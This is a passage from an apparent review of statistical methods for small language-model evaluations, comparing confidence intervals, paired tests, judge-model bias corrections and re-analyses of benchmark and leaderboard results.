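| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 96.2% |

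With 30 scenarios, the normal approximation has 80% coverage in Arawjo's simulated data, 87% in Bowyer and colleagues' design and 91% in the real data. Coverage is lowest in Arawjo's data because the simulated pass rates are more often extreme. The 80% figure is therefore the most relevant for an evaluator who expects a model to misbehave in very few scenarios.

Arawjo also reports each method's coverage in its worst combination of pass rate and size: 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson, 90.8% for Wilson, 81.0% for the uniform-prior Bayesian interval and 17% for the normal approximation. Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a different prior, did about as well as Wilson. Arawjo says the choice of Wilson was for consistency with the library's other frequentist methods.

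### Does the design favour Bayesian intervals?

In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true pass rates from the uniform distribution, which is also the prior in their Bayesian method. Given any dataset, the true pass rate then has a 95% probability of being inside the Bayesian interval, so the interval's average coverage over all datasets must also be 95%. The simulation could therefore confirm that the code works, but it could not have produced evidence against the method. The guarantee applies only to the average, so coverage of 88% at a pass rate of 98% is possible because coverage is above 95% at other pass rates.

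They tested what happens when the prior is wrong by drawing the true pass rates from three narrower distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were too wide with few questions, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the pass rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 datasets for each, with much the same results. They conclude that Bayesian coverage generally does not fall below that of the normal approximation. This is convincing for moderate pass rates, but they did not test fixed pass rates above 95%, where the uniform prior starts to cause trouble.

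The simulations of clustered questions have a more serious version of this problem. Here the datasets had 10, 30, 100 or 300 questions in clusters of five, so 30 questions meant six clusters. The pass rate in each cluster varied around the model's overall pass rate θ:

θ<sub>cluster</sub> ~ Beta( dθ, d(1 − θ) )

The correlation between two scores in the same cluster is 1/(1 + d), so a small d makes the clusters very different from one another. Bowyer and colleagues drew d from a distribution with mean 1, which gives an average correlation of about 0.6. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at every size. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few clusters.

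That Bayesian model also had the correct prior for d. When Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors, they changed the distribution of θ but not that of d, which is harder to estimate from six clusters. Their prior gives a probability of only 8% to correlations of 0.28 or less, although MGSM's translated maths problems have a correlation of roughly 0.28. It makes a correlation as low as the 0.04 that Qiu found on SWE-bench Verified practically impossible. With this prior, an evaluator whose scenarios are only weakly related would probably get intervals that are much too wide.

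The competing methods were also weak. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist methods for such data. They tested clustered standard errors with cut-offs from the normal distribution, but not with the larger t distribution cut-offs used for few clusters, and did not test the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap. Their simulation confirms that the uncorrected formula fails with six clusters, as economists had found, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian model is the best replacement.

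Their last setting for a single model is the F1 score of a classifier, for example a monitor that flags dangerous transcripts. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really are dangerous, recall is the share of dangerous transcripts that the monitor flags, and F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is not an average over transcripts, so the ordinary standard error does not apply. In simulations that again drew the true values from the prior, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow with few transcripts, and the Bayesian intervals contained the true value at close to the stated rate. The delta method, a standard extension of the central limit theorem, gives approximate intervals for smooth functions of averages such as F1, although Bowyer and colleagues say that the theorem cannot be used here. These intervals would probably also be poor in small samples.

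### Partial credit and rubric grades

Arawjo simulated 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1 and 13 distributions of grades from 1 to 5. Some were deliberately awkward, such as one with 70% of scores exactly zero and another with most answers either very good or very bad.

With 30 scenarios, the percentile bootstrap had coverage of 90.5% for continuous scores and 93.5% for rubric grades. The t-interval on a logit scale, which Arawjo recommends, had coverage of 95.3% and 95.7%. In the worst case for continuous scores, coverage was 37% for the bootstrap and 90% for the logit t-interval. The difference was smaller on subsamples of real continuous scores, with coverage of 93.2% for the bootstrap and 95.7% for the logit t-interval.

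Because of these results, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 scenarios. Arawjo describes the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score, as an exception for continuous scores and rubric grades. The detailed results support this for differences between two models (96.1% for continuous scores with 30 scenarios) but not for one model's continuous scores (92.7%). Smooth bootstrap intervals also tend to become too wide as the number of scenarios grows, so Arawjo does not recommend the method for general use.

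The worst-case figure of 90% applies only to the distributions that Arawjo simulated, and none of them resembles a model that does well on nearly every scenario and scores zero on a few. For the earlier example of such a model, which scores zero on 5% of scenarios, the logit t-interval misses the population mean in at least a fifth of 30-scenario evaluations.

The library does not report statistics for fewer than 15 scenarios, a cutoff based only loosely on the simulations. Arawjo explains that false positives were hardest to control with so few scenarios without losing power, and that other researchers had found corrections for model judges unreliable with very few human labels. The cutoff is not a mathematical limit, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are valid for any number of independent scenarios, including the 12 in the data-leakage study, although they would be very wide.

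### Comparing two models

Bowyer and colleagues first simulated two models tested on separate questions. With few questions, normal-approximation intervals for the gap between the models covered the true value far less often than stated. Using the t distribution improved coverage, but they call the resulting intervals "clearly not useful" because some were wider than 1. That objection applies to their smallest datasets. With 30 questions, the t interval is only about 4% wider than the normal one.

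For models that share the same questions, the main simulation compared a paired Bayesian model with the normal approximation and the bootstrap. Both alternatives had very low coverage in the small datasets. But when the two models' pass rates were fixed and equal, the paired normal approximation and the Bayesian method had very similar coverage, and the false-positive rate depends on coverage in this case. The Bayesian method had better coverage only as the gap between the pass rates grew. The poor average coverage in the main simulation mostly came from pairs of models with very different pass rates, which uniform random draws often produce.

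Arawjo included methods that Bowyer and colleagues left out, such as the Bonett-Price interval. Some of the simulated comparisons were very lopsided, with nearly every discordant pair favouring the same model. The last three columns of the table cover all the sizes in the simulated data, and the power is an average over small and moderate true gaps.

| Method for paired pass/fail scores | Coverage, 30 simulated scenarios | Coverage, 30 real scenarios | Worst coverage | False positives | Power |
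|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 76.4% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |
| Bayesian paired model | 98.0% | 96.6% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bonett-Price | 98.3% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |

Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price because it has better worst-case coverage and a lower false-positive rate than the Bayesian model, and is faster. The advantage is small. Each combination had only 300 simulated datasets, so the difference between 91.7% and 89.0% is eight datasets and could easily be chance. Both methods have false-positive rates well below 5%, and the Bayesian model has somewhat more power. With 30 scenarios, either is a reasonable choice, and Bonett-Price is easier to calculate and explain.

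Arawjo reports that the Bayesian model also deteriorates beyond about 125 scenarios. A likely reason is the importance sampling, because fewer of the 10,000 combinations drawn from the prior fit the results as the data accumulate. More draws or a better sampling method would probably fix this.

The bootstrap's coverage is very low in the simulated data, yet it rarely gives false positives. When a small sample contains no discordant pairs, the bootstrap interval is a single point at zero. This is correct if the two models are equally good, but it misses the true gap if one model is, say, 8 points better. So for pass/fail scores, the bootstrap's errors are mainly about the size of a gap. Arawjo writes that no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage on paired pass/fail data even with 100 scenarios. This is true only of the simulated data, since the percentile version had 88.6% coverage there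 and 95.5% on the real data.

Among the paired pass/fail methods with good average coverage, a modified version of an interval by May and Johnson gave the narrowest intervals, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in one case. For differences between rubric grades, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval because it was narrower than the logit t-interval and had about the same coverage. The two research groups therefore disagree mainly about which method suits paired pass/fail scores, and less about Bayesian methods in general.

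The simulations also tested the p-values. With 30 scenarios and a significance level of 5%, these were the false-positive rates on simulated data:

| Test | Pass/fail | Continuous | Rubric grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 0.7% | | |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1.5% | | |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Paired t-test | 2.6% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

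For pass/fail scores, all the tests produce fewer false positives than their significance level allows, so their main weakness is low power. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee that its false positive rate will stay within that level, but its overall rate was 1.5%, though it reached 7.7% in one case. For comparisons of several models, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method only with 30 or more scenarios because of its false positive rate in the simulations. On real pass/fail data, it produced at least one false positive in 7.8% of evaluations with ten scenarios and 2.5% with 30.

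These differences between tests mostly disappear in larger evaluations. Kotawala simulated evaluations with 500 shared questions, running 1,500 trials for each of five combinations of pass rate (50% to 90%) and correlation between the two models. The chi-squared, exact, mid-p and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test and a paired bootstrap all had false-positive rates within 1.1 points of 5%. To compare power, Kotawala chose gaps between the two models for which the formula predicted 80% power. The median power was 79% for the chi-squared, mid-p and bootstrap tests and 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests, which fell about 10 points short in the worst case.

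Kotawala also checked the sample-size formula on three real pairs of models with gaps between 6 and 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala used the formula to calculate the number of questions needed for 80% power, then drew 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples. The formula overestimates power for 30 scenarios, where the exact test had about 66% power in the earlier calculation instead of the planned 80%.

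### How much of this contradicts Miller?

The simulations support Miller's advice to skip the bootstrap for a plain average. For one model's pass/fail score, the percentile bootstrap had almost the same coverage as the normal approximation at every sample size, so the extra computation did not meaningfully improve coverage. Both Arawjo and Bowyer et al. go further and advise against the bootstrap in small evaluations.

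Kotawala, however, recommends a paired bootstrap for graded scores. This differs from Arawjo's warning about the bootstrap mostly because Kotawala tested evaluations with hundreds of questions. Even in small evaluations, the bootstrap does only slightly worse than the alternatives on graded differences. In Arawjo's simulations with 30 scenarios, it had 93.5% coverage for continuous paired differences, compared with 95.1% for the logit t-interval. The warning is most justified for pass/fail scores and for single scores near 0 or 1.

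Miller recommends the normal approximation for large evaluations but doesn't say how large they must be. In one of his examples, an invented model scores 83.6% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The normal approximation gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.3% and Wilson's method gives 77.2% to 88.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters in this example.

Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the true pass rate as well as the number of scenarios. At a true pass rate of 50%, it works with 30 scenarios. At 95%, its coverage is 78% with 30 scenarios, 88% with 100 and about 92% with 300. The threshold of "a few hundred" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper is therefore reasonable for high scores but unnecessarily strict for scores near 50%.

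The remaining disagreement is about which method should be the default. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but they would still replace it everywhere because the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large evaluations. Miller's approach is convenient because one formula covers pass/fail scores, partial credit, clusters and paired differences. With a few dozen scenarios, that convenience doesn't justify the loss of coverage, at least for pass/fail scores.

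These simulations don't settle the question of clusters, because Arawjo simulated only independent scenarios and Bowyer and colleagues left out the standard corrections. An evaluator with few templates therefore has to rely mainly on the economists' simulations.

### Random draws by construction

Subsampling real benchmark results gives more realistic scores than drawing from an artificial distribution. In an example from Arawjo, a small language model sorted 120 support tickets into categories with eight prompts. Arawjo then repeatedly drew 20 of the 120 tickets at random and treated them as the whole evaluation. In 43% of the draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best of the eight. Percentile bootstrap intervals for the gap between two prompts contained the true gap 88% of the time.

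Bonett-Price intervals corrected for the 28 comparisons were much safer, with at least one of the 28 missing in only 0.6% of the draws. But they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. The 97% may be too high for a larger population. Drawing 80 of 120 tickets without replacement covers two thirds of the population, which makes the standard error about 42% smaller than it would be for 80 tickets from an unlimited supply.

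In all these studies, a computer draws the scenarios at random. The 30 questions Arawjo takes from a benchmark are a true random sample of that benchmark, however the questions were written or selected, and the artificial datasets are random draws too. The simulations therefore cannot test the assumption that a team's 30 hand-written scenarios are like a random sample from the super-population. They can only show which methods fail even when that assumption is true. A method with 95% coverage in every simulation could have much lower coverage in practice if the team tended to write unusually hard scenarios or kept those on which an earlier model had failed.

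### Scores from a model acting as judge

The simulations so far also assume the scores are correct. In many evaluations, another language model, called a judge, grades the transcripts. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its grades with human grades, and if agreement is high, they use the judge's scores in ordinary statistical tests. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and found that these tests can give far too many false positives even when agreement is high.

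For grades from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures where 1 is perfect agreement. It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate could still be about 37% with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Measures of agreement mostly reflect whether the judge and the humans rank individual answers in the same way, but a comparison of two models depends on whether the judge's errors favour one of them. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the judge adds 0.05 to each of B's scores because of B's style. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, a test on 30 scenarios gives a significant difference 15% of the time. A more consistent judge makes fewer random errors and so agrees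 more with humans. If the smaller random errors reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the same bias produces a false positive 78% of the time.

More scenarios also make the problem worse, because adding them shrinks the ordinary standard error without reducing the judge's bias. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the false-positive rate rises from 15% with 30 scenarios to 82% with 300. In a small evaluation, a slight bias may therefore matter less than the uncertainty from having so few scenarios.

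Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grades had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human grades, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A test on the models' grades found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

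Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. Humans grade a random subset of the scenarios, and the analyst uses that subset to estimate the judge's average error. In the simplest version, the corrected result is the judge's average over all scenarios plus the average of (human grade − judge's grade) over the subset. For example, if the judge puts A 3 points ahead of B on 300 scenarios, but overstates A's lead by 2 points on the 30 that humans also graded, the corrected lead is 1 point. The standard error includes the uncertainty about those 2 points, so the interval is wider than one calculated from the judge's scores alone. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human grades poorly. In the essay example, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random subsets of human grades, and the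 difference was significant in 5% of them.

The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's grades and the human ones. If humans grade N<sub>lab</sub> of N scenarios, the corrected result is about as precise as

N<sub>lab</sub> / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − N<sub>lab</sub>/N) )

human grades would be without a judge. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that level, 30 human grades and 300 scenarios are worth about 47 human grades. If there are only 30 scenarios and humans grade 15 of them, the result is worth about 19. Arawjo's library doesn't offer the correction for fewer than 50 scenarios. With a few dozen scenarios, it is usually better for humans to grade every transcript.

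## Re-analyses of recorded evaluation results

Theory and simulation do not determine some quantities, such as how often two real models disagree on a scenario and how much of the gap between them comes from luck in single runs. Researchers can measure these if an evaluation's records include every model's result on every scenario. Most such records come from benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, so applying the findings to an evaluation with 30 scenarios is an extrapolation.

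### Comparing every pair of models

Wang analysed millions of question-level results using a method the paper calls all-pairs paired, which calculates the variance of the paired difference for each pair of models on a benchmark. If the models answered each question several times, the method also splits this variance into between-scenario and within-scenario parts. Wang plots these variances against accuracy, leaving out pairs more than five standard errors apart because those models clearly differ.

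With few runs per question, the analysis has to subtract the leftover run-to-run noise from the between-scenario part. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five runs per problem. Without the correction, the estimate for the paired difference was typically off by about 70%, even in resampled datasets of 2,000 problems.

The total variance turned out to be easy to predict. For two models with similar accuracy p and one run per question,

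Var(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) ≈ p(1 − p)

The variance of the paired difference on a question is typically about p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's pass/fail score when its pass rate is p. An unpaired comparison has the sum of two such variances, so pairing typically halves the variance. Wang explains this pattern by assuming that each question has a pass probability u that is the same for both AI models. Across questions, u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so many questions have pass probabilities close to 0 or 1. Since the two models' runs are independent, the variance of their difference on one question is 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p) across questions.

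In that simple model, the whole paired variance is within-scenario. Real models do differ in which questions they find hard, but Wang found that this usually contributes less than the variation between runs. On MATH500, the within-scenario standard error of the gap was about twice the between-scenario one. The website that accompanies Wang's paper gives figures for two sets of software repair tasks:

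| Standard error, in points | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Between-scenario part | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gap between two models | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Between-scenario part | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The choice of tasks accounts for about two thirds of the variance in one model's score, but only 1% to 3% of the variance in the gap between two models. The models in these pairs are probably unusually similar. The public SWE-bench leaderboard has only one run per task, which isn't enough to separate the variance due to task choice from the rest, so the figures may come from closely related models, such as successive versions saved during training.

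Zhou and colleagues found that repeated runs barely narrowed the interval for one model's score, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Repeated runs can be more useful in a paired comparison, where much of the variation in scenario difficulty cancels out but the random variation between runs adds up across the two models.

How much of the between-scenario variance cancels in a paired comparison depends on the models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model had a between-scenario variance of 0.143 and a within-scenario variance of 0.040 on 87 tasks. If a second agent had the same variances, the within-scenario part of the paired variance would be 0.080, and the between-scenario part would be 2 × 0.143 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two agents' scenario means. The within-scenario part would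 be larger only if r were above 0.72.

Wang's data also support Miller's warning about lowering the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the paired variance was within scenarios at temperature 0.8 and between scenarios at 0.2, but the total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

The rule of thumb doesn't hold when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, where the variance is closer to that of independent guesses. It may also not hold for rubric grades or measures of misbehaviour, because all of Wang's data are pass/fail scores for correct answers. Wang also didn't correct for clustering, although SWE-bench tasks come from a small number of code repositories.

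### The measured gain from pairing and repeated runs

Wang illustrates the gain with models that pass about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The last column gives the smallest observed gap that is significant at the 0.05 level.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 to 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
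| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

The 11-point figure in the first row is 10.8 before rounding. Reducing it to between 2 and 4 points without pairing or averaging would take roughly 7 to 30 times as many problems. For a test to have 80% power, the true gap would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold, or 3 to 6 points for the last row.

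A second example compares two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint. Wang tested both on SWE-bench Verified throughout training, and B consistently scored higher than A. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.0005.

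The size of that improvement is consistent with the measured variances. The between-scenario standard error was about a sixth of the within-scenario standard error, so averaging five runs per scenario should multiply the ratio by about 2.1, from 1.7 to 3.6. With 36 runs per scenario, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of its single-run value, which would otherwise take about 18 times as many scenarios with one run each. This gain is close to the best case because the two models had so much in common.

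A persistent gap between two models' training curves is sometimes weak evidence that one model is better. Wang imagines that half of a benchmark's 100 questions, chosen at random, leak into the training data of each of two models, A and B, and that by luck B sees 5% more of them than A. If each model can answer only the leaked questions it has seen, B's curve stays above A's throughout training, yet B is no better on new questions. The curves show only the variation between runs, so they are reliable only when that variation is much larger than the variation between questions.

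Kotawala measured the gain from pairing alone, using question-level results for five open models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Across the 40 comparisons, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The median is close to the factor of two that Wang's rule predicts. This gain is relative to an unpaired analysis. Kotawala presents it as an improvement on Miller's sample-size formula, but that formula already assumes pairing.

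Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that mistakenly halves the required sample size. It takes the number of questions that some power calculators give for each of two separate groups and multiplies it by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing, where ρ is the correlation between the models' scores. This leaves out the variance of one of the two models. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

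Runs of an agent can also vary a lot on a large benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and each set-up's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, one agent scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their power analysis, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. These run counts correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. They don't account for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to differences in score on those 500 tasks.

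### What an average can hide

Averaging over enough runs makes any consistent difference significant, however small it is in practice. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With one run per question, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, but with enough runs the 1-point gap becomes significant. If each model instead answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%.

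The model with the higher average can also be the less useful one. Suppose model A solves each problem on 10% of attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. A's average is 10% and B's is 50%. But if a user can check solutions and keep trying, A eventually solves every problem, while B still solves only half. This could matter in a safety evaluation, because an attacker who can retry may get more from a model that occasionally complies with each harmful request than from one that always complies with a few.

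These measures can differ widely, as Bjarnason and colleagues' records show. In one set-up, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Wang recommends averages for most controlled experiments, such as testing a change to a model's architecture, but not when the change could make the model's answers more or less varied.

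### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the benchmark has at least as many questions as a test would need for 80% power, assuming that the true gap equals the observed one. The observed gap must then be at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less. An unresolved gap can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level.

Of the 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 with larger gaps were resolved. Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the number unresolved to 14. One of the original 11 is the HellaSwag pair with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054. Resolving its gap of 0.46 points would take about 20,000 questions, twice as many as the benchmark has, so the evidence is weak under either test.

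Kotawala also compared adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved. Three of these had p-values from 0.096 to 0.85, but the fourth had a p-value of 0.007, so calling all four rankings unsupported would be too strong.

When Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, six of the nine gaps were unresolved. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points. Resolving that gap would take 433 questions without clustering but 13,621 with it, because much of the lead came from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but subjects averaged about 859 questions each, so clustering increased the variance by a factor of 31.5.

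The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in half gave five, random groups gave four, and grouping questions by how hard the models found them gave nine. The correction is appropriate only if the claim treats the 14 subjects as representative of a wider range that the benchmark could have covered.

### One published claim, analysed twice

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. The researchers concluded that language models do not carry out formal reasoning. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, re-analyses the published scores.

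The post first examines the variation in each model's score across the 50 new sets, a variation the original paper treats as surprising. For the two models it discusses in detail, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o, each model's scores on the new sets fell well inside the Wilson interval for its score on the 100 original questions. Among the models with published score ranges, the intervals tended to be wider than the ranges, probably because all 50 sets came from the same 100 templates.

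It then uses Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test for pass rates, to compare each model's scores on the original and new questions. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. The other 21 results are weak evidence that nothing changed. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and with only 100 original questions, an unpaired test would detect a true drop of that size less than half the time.

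A test across models was more sensitive. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, so the post selects one model from each of seven families and applies the Wilcoxon test to their changes in score. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. In another version of the benchmark, which adds an irrelevant statement to each question, all 25 models did significantly worse, and the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.016, the smallest possible with seven models.

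Even a real decline would not prove that the models cannot reason. In the template printed in the original paper, the new numbers are larger than the ones they replace, which makes arithmetic mistakes more likely. The post estimates that this would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This decrease is equal to most of the model's observed drop, but the estimate comes from only one template.

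The blog post had no results for individual questions, so its analysis could not account for the shared templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) reran 20 of the models and kept the results for each question. They fitted a mixed model, like NIST's, with a random effect for each template, and bootstrapped whole templates. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, a larger share than in the blog post. A matched analysis would be expected to find a larger share, but the models and runs also differed.

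Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were generally larger. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, the change was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The better design made the tests more sensitive, and it also revealed that larger numbers were one cause of the change, which no significance test would have found.

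### Extrapolating to 30 scenarios

The leaderboard records suggest how many discordant pairs to expect in a small evaluation. The table scales some of Kotawala's counts down to 30 scenarios and compares them with Wang's rule.

| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Scaled to 30 scenarios | Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, two Calme models | 52 of 12,032 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B | 544 of 10,042 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
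| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B | 178 of 1,172 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Winogrande, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | 241 of 1,267 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a Calme model and Reflection-70B | 2,947 of 12,032 | 7.3 | 6.7 |

The rule works well for some unrelated models but badly for closely related ones, which almost always give the same answers. Even where it works, it predicts few discordant pairs, only 30p(1 − p) for two equally good models with pass rate p, which is at most 7.5. An exact test can be significant only with at least six discordant pairs, and the rule predicts that many only if the pass rate is between about 28% and 72%. In most single-run comparisons of similar models on 30 scenarios, the exact test would have almost no chance of a significant result.

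Repeated runs could help more. The next table gives the minimum detectable effect for 30 scenarios at 80% power, calculated from the measured variances using the normal approximation. The calculation assumes that Wang's averaged HumanEval figures contain only between-scenario variance.

| Source of the variances | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's invented example (correlation of 0.5) | 33 points | 17 points | 15 points |
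| HumanEval | 26 points | 10 to 15 points | 7 to 13 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, probably similar models | 22 points | 7 points | 3 points |

If a small evaluation behaved like these benchmarks, ten runs per scenario would be enough to detect gaps of 10 to 15 points between ordinary pairs of models, and perhaps smaller gaps between two versions of one model. The last column is the least reliable because a few scenarios on which one model consistently fails can change the between-scenario variance considerably, and a sample of only 30 could easily contain none of them.

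Clustering might matter less for the gap between two models than for a single model's score. The correlation of 0.036 that raised the variance 31.5-fold on MMLU-Pro would raise it by only 14% with five scenarios per template. But variants of one template are much more alike than questions from one school subject, so their correlation would probably be higher.

The yearly AIME mathematics competition provides a partial check on the extrapolation, because it has 30 problems and researchers often run models on it many times. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, gives standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for averages of 16, 32 and 64 runs. These figures imply a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points for a single run. Wang's Beta distribution predicts 6.5 points for a model that passes half of 30 problems, so this part of the extrapolation seems sound.

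Other AIME results look even more variable. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) plots 50 runs per model on the 2025 problems, and one model's scores range from 30% to 70%, though smoothing in the plot probably widens that range a little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks, based on 20 runs of each of nine models. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation for 30 independent pass/fail problems can't exceed 9.1 points.

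Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points per run, the gap between two models with ten runs each must still be about 6 points to be significant on the same 30 problems, and larger if the choice of problems is taken into account. When they re-tested several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the reported gains on the 2024 problems were within the original model's chance variation.

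Agents may vary more than models answering short questions. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16 (50%). About 20% of the LeetCode problems in Zhou and colleagues' study had mixed results. The amount of variation can be hard to estimate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in a second set with the same configuration. An evaluator who plans the number of runs from an earlier experiment should therefore allow a wide margin.

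Harder scenarios do not make up for having few of them. Chance can affect scores even on long tasks whose solutions nobody could guess. Wang illustrates this with an imaginary model that copies either A's or B's result on each scenario at random. In the invented example, it would pass the 17 scenarios that A and B both pass and a random number of the eight discordant ones. Its score would range from 17 to 25, with a standard deviation of 1.4 scenarios. It would match or beat A's 24 passes 3.5% of the time, which is half the p-value of the exact McNemar test.

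Very hard scenarios can make a comparison less informative. At a pass rate of 10%, Wang's rule predicts fewer than three discordant pairs in 30 scenarios. According to the companion website, 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 39% of those in SWE-bench Pro were not solved by any of the 150 models. At those rates, 6 to 12 of 30 scenarios would contribute nothing to a comparison between any two of those models.

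## How evaluators report small evaluations in practice

Most papers that introduce a language model benchmark compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 such papers and found that 16.0% used either.

### The survey behind the 16% figure

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out most of the rest, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. One expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. A second expert did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers, and the two experts' answers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52 across the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement). The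 true share may therefore differ from 16% by a few points.

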